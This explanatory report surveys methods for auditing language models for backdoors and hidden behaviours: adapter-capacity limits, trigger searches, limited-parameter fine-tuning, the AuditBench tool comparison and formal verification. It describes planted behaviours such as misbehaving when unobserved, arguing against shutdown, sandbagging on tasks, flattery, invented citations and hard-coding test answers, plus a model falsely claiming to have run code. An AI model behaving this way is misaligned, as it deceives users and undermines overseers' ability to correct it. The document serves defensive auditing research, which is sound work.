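Developers often fine-tune a language model with LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two much thinner matrices, called an adapter. The length of the thin matrices' shorter side is the adapter's rank. A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters, while the matrix itself has 16.8 million.

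If the auditor trusts the original model, any behaviour planted during fine-tuning must fit in the adapter. Tan and colleagues found that adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, depending on their rank and placement. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, a rank-1 adapter stored 2.39 bits per parameter and a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, one on the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while one on the attention layers stored only 2.03.

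The gap was wider in Qwen2.5-0.5B, at 2.27 bits against 0.53. This may be because a feed-forward adapter changes the model's internal state at a position directly, while an attention adapter acts only through what the model gathers from earlier positions.

An adapter stored about as much on a frozen model with random weights as on a pretrained one, once the model's outputs could be scaled. Without scaling, the adapter on the random model stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's outputs were too weak to make any token more than about 2% likely. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that scaled the outputs, it stored 3.23 bits per parameter. The same adapter on a pretrained model, with the same extra number, stored 2.96.

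A rank-1 adapter on all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 550,000 parameters. In the longest run it stored about 2.5 bits per parameter, or

550,000 × 2.5 ≈ 1.4 million bits.

That is enough for about 29,000 arbitrary backdoors at the running example's 47.6 bits each, compared with 880 million for the whole model at measured capacity. A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 80 million bits, or about 1.9 million backdoors.

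These figures are estimates, not guaranteed ceilings, because the amount stored was still rising when training stopped. The adapter's file size gives a guaranteed ceiling. At 16 bits per parameter, the smaller adapter's file holds 8.8 million bits, enough for about 196,000 arbitrary backdoors.

### When the adapter's size is no guide

The limit covers only what fine-tuning added. If the original model already has a backdoor, a small adapter can leave it intact. An adapter can also bring out a skill that the original model has but does not show, and this may take very few bits. The 13-parameter adapter that made a model better at mathematics held at most 208 bits.

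The limit also doesn't apply to triggers that follow a rule. The parity rule that turns half of all three-token strings into triggers needs a table of 393,216 bits, less than a third of what the 550,000-parameter adapter stored. An auditor can therefore conclude that this adapter has no room for a million unrelated backdoors, but it could still have a million or more triggers that follow a rule.

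### How the training method affects what gets in

Tan and colleagues also compared how much supervised fine-tuning and GRPO store. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to each prompt. Both methods trained the same kind of adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, to find a requested item in a personnel record included in the prompt.

The researchers planted questions among the training examples, such as a request for a certain user's code. The answer to each was a random number that did not appear in the prompt, so the question worked like a trigger with an arbitrary response. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in two-digit answers and 60% of those in eight-digit answers, while GRPO stored none in either case.

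A model trained with GRPO learns an answer only if it happens to produce that answer and is rewarded for it. For a two-digit secret that appeared 64 times, the model produced 1,536 answers over the whole run, and at most ten were correct. It never produced any of the eight-digit answers.

Both methods reached 100% accuracy on ordinary questions about records, so a test of the main task would not have shown which adapter held the secrets.

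Knowing that a developer used only reinforcement learning is therefore some evidence against arbitrary planted replies that the model would hardly ever give by itself, but not against behaviour it already produces fairly often, which rewards can strengthen. In a separate test on three-digit addition, which the model mostly got right from the start, GRPO stored roughly a third as much information about its training examples as supervised fine-tuning did. An attacker could also plant a reply with a few supervised examples before reinforcement learning begins.

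### Searching the training records

Full training records can greatly shorten the search for triggers. A fine-tuning dataset of 100 million tokens contains at most 100 million different three-token strings, and an auditor who sends a million prompts a second can try them all in 100 seconds. Trying every such string from an original training set of 10 trillion tokens would take up to 116 days, compared with 71 years for all possible three-token strings.

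This search works if the attacker planted the backdoor with training examples that contain the trigger. It can succeed even if the trigger is defined by a rule, because the examples that taught the rule also contain triggers. But the records must be complete, and someone must confirm that the developer trained on them. If an attacker edits the weights directly, the records will contain no evidence of the backdoor.

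Some behaviours have no examples in the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues gave models hidden behaviours by training them on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, without any conversations that demonstrated it. A conditional policy may also arise from training data without anyone intending it, and there may be no single example that shows it.

### Fine-tuning the model and watching how it learns

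Limited-parameter fine-tuning, which Kane and colleagues developed, tests for a hidden behaviour by measuring how easily a model learns to show it openly. It relies on existing behaviours being easier to bring out than new ones are to teach. The auditor needs examples of the suspected behaviour but not its trigger. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred examples in which an assistant plainly shows the suspected behaviour.
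2. Choose a random share of the trainable parameters, such as 5%, and fine-tune only those on the examples for 100 steps. For large models, the trainable parameters are those of an adapter.
3. Every ten steps, have another language model score how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts.
4. Repeat the training with all the trainable parameters, and divide the first score by the second. The result is the recovered elicitability. If the model scores 60 with 5% of the parameters and 80 with all of them, it is 0.75.
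5. Repeat everything with a control, which can be a similar model that lacks the behaviour, or the same model with examples of a different behaviour that it is not thought to have.

A high score suggests a hidden behaviour only if the controls score much lower. If fine-tuning changes too small a share of the parameters, the model learns nothing, and if it changes too large a share, the controls learn the behaviour just as well.

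Kane and colleagues first tested the method on five pairs of models made from Qwen3-8B. In each pair, one model misbehaved when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers, while the other behaved well under the same prompts. The misbehaviours were endorsing faulty reasoning, leaving out obvious risks, doing only part of a task, arguing against being shut down, and recommending harmful quick fixes.

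Ten prompting attacks, such as writing part of the model's reply for it or asking it to play another character, failed to tell the models in each pair apart. When the researchers trained 5% of the parameters on examples without the triggering system prompt, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs. They also trained each of the five models with hidden behaviours, but not their well-behaved partners, on all five sets of examples. Four of the models recovered their own behaviour almost fully and the other behaviours much less. The fifth model's hidden behaviour was doing only part of a task, and none of the five models learned it at this setting.

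The method also separated seven *AuditBench* models from the Qwen3-14B model they came from. In this test, the examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed safety checks and called for powerful models to be released quickly. Kane and colleagues had chosen these seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly, so models with subtler behaviours might be harder to separate.

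Two further tests used behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and it recovered this behaviour with 15–25% of the adapter's parameters, while two control models did not. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that produce this behaviour, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for false claims of having run code, and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

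The results are promising, but Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, and they do not know how often it gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger, and it can test only for behaviours the auditor has thought of.

The computing time depends on the number of suspected behaviours, not the number of possible triggers. The 993 runs on the five Qwen3-8B models averaged about 18 minutes each on one high-end chip. Testing all 1,024 responses in the running example, with one limited and one full run for each, would take about 600 chip-hours, plus the controls. It is unclear whether the method would work there, because the behaviours in the experiments were broad habits, whereas almost any model can quickly learn to repeat one fixed sentence.

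### Investigating with a set of tools

An auditor who doesn't know what to suspect has to explore. Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench* to compare tools for this. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour, varying how they planted it and how they trained the model to deny it.

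The auditor in these tests was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write system prompts and talk to the suspect model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
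|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with many generated openings | 51.6% |
| The same methods, with the auditor writing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

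The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts and returned all the answers together, without needing access to the weights. Without that help, the auditor often ignored or misused a tool. In two thirds of the runs where the auditor could have the audited model continue plain text, it never did.

Tools that read internal activity helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that were easiest to audit. But useful evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A tool showed internal features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

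The training method made a large difference to how easy a model was to audit. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from descriptive documents, and had then learned to deny it by imitating corrected answers. Audits of these models had an average success rate of 51.3% across tools. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and had learned to deny it from both good and bad answers, using a method called KTO. Audits of these averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

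A stronger auditor would probably do better. Repeating an audit may help if its failures are due to chance, but often they are not. In one of the models that opposed AI regulation, ordinary conversation revealed the behaviour in only one of 16 runs, while a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words revealed it in 14.

Each *AuditBench* model has just one planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how well an auditor would find all the behaviours of a model with several. If an auditor had an independent 58% chance of finding each of ten behaviours, the chance of finding all ten would be 0.4%. In a real audit, the auditor also doesn't know in advance how many behaviours there are, so can't tell when to stop.

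### Proving a property from the weights

Formal verification tries to prove that no input in a specified set can produce a specified kind of output. A successful proof covers every trigger in the set, including ones nobody would think to try.

This is difficult because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on, with a positive output, or off. Each pattern of on and off units is a separate case. Within one case the network is linear, and a standard method called linear programming can quickly check whether any input produces that pattern and breaks the property. But U units have up to 2^U patterns. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that the problem becomes easy if no unit can switch off, because there is then only one case.

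Checking whether any input makes a network break a given property is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a fast method that always works. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which someone can quickly confirm a "yes" when given the right evidence, which here is an input that breaks the property. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) credits this result for ReLU networks to the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verification program. The proof turns 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, into a question about a network.

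A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, builds the network as follows:

- Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
- The first layer works out whether each possible part of a clause, such as "a is true" or "c is false", holds.
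- For each clause, the next layer counts how many of its three parts hold, a number s, and computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). This is 0 if none of the parts hold and 1 otherwise.
- The output adds up these values, which gives the number of satisfied clauses.

The network can output m only if some choice of values satisfies all the clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 give no higher an output than the whole numbers they round to. The network has 4n + 2m + 1 units besides its inputs, so a problem with 51 variables and 200 clauses needs only 605. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether such a network can output m could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

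Checking is hard even for simple networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for deep networks only four units wide. Checking is still hard when there is a trusted earlier version of the model to compare against. According to *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), finding an input on which two networks give different top answers is also NP-complete.

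The problem is easier for shallow networks with few inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) explains that the units of a shallow network divide the input space with hyperplanes, and that a program can check the resulting regions one by one. For a fixed number of inputs, the number of regions grows only as a power of the number of units. For example, 1,000 units with three inputs create at most about 167 million regions. With thousands of inputs, there can be far too many regions to list.

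Searching for a backdoor can be harder still if the auditor asks whether some string makes the model misbehave whatever the surrounding text. The auditor can no longer confirm a candidate trigger quickly, because they would have to check it in every possible text. Wurm proves that a version of this problem belongs to a complexity class one level above NP. Unless a widely held assumption about these classes is wrong, the auditor can't solve it with a manageable number of ordinary verification checks.

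All these results concern the worst case. A particular network may be easy to check, but an attacker can try to make it hard to check. Verification programs that always reach an answer may need exponential time. Faster ones approximate each unit's behaviour with something simpler, and may fail to prove a property that is true. Language models use smooth functions in place of ReLU, and checking networks with these functions is at least as hard.

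For the running example, trying every string is probably a better exhaustive method than verification. A model with 400,000 ReLU units would have up to 2^400,000 on-off patterns, but there are only 2^51 three-token strings. Verification is more useful where inputs vary continuously, as in a small network that controls a machine, because no list of tests can cover every input.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

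NP-completeness does not show how long a check must take. For that, researchers rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. Wurm's networks are about as large as the formulas they represent, so if ETH is true, checking a network takes time exponential in its number of units in the worst case.

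In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm that even counts the solutions. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as about

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Any estimate of the cost of verification that assumed ETH has therefore lost its support. The proofs of NP-completeness did not use ETH and still stand. P versus NP, the question of whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions at all, remains open, as Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes.

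Slightly weaker estimates may still be right. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose relying on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It allows the new algorithms but rules out any that solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for a fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. If the conjecture holds, the paper's rules for transferring such limits, combined with Wurm's construction, imply that no method could check every network of U units in 2^(U^0.99) steps.

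The new algorithms don't make verification faster in practice, because any formula large enough to benefit would be too large for any computer to store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type would bring any gain below about 2^6,000 variables.

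### Comparing the routes

Only some of these methods can support a claim that something is absent. The adapter's file size limits how many arbitrary behaviours fine-tuning can have added, a search of the records can rule out every string in them, and verification can rule out every input in a stated set. Limited-parameter fine-tuning and investigation with tools can reveal a hidden behaviour, but failing to find one does not show that none exists.

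The methods also depend on different assumptions, so an auditor can use one to find behaviours that another would miss. For example, an auditor who trusts the original model and has complete fine-tuning records can test every string in them, then use limited-parameter fine-tuning to look for broad habits the model may have picked up from descriptions.

| Method | What it can certify | What it assumes | Cost as the model grows | Cost as behaviours multiply |
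|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit from adapter size | A maximum number of arbitrary behaviours added in fine-tuning | Trusted original model, no rules or existing skills | None; only the adapter's size matters | None |
| Search of training records | No string in the records is a trigger in the tested context | Complete records, misbehaviour the auditor can recognise | In proportion to parameters, for each string | Little; depends on the length of the records |
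| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Nothing; gives evidence about a suspected behaviour | Examples of the behaviour, suitable controls | Roughly in proportion to parameters, for each run | In proportion to the number of suspected behaviours |
| Investigation with tools | Nothing about absence | An investigator able to form the right hypothesis | Roughly in proportion to parameters, for each prompt | Unknown; *AuditBench* models have one planted behaviour each |
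| Formal verification | No input in a stated set breaks a stated property | A precise property, an exact description of the network | Exponential in the worst case, for known complete methods | One proof per property, which may cover many behaviours |
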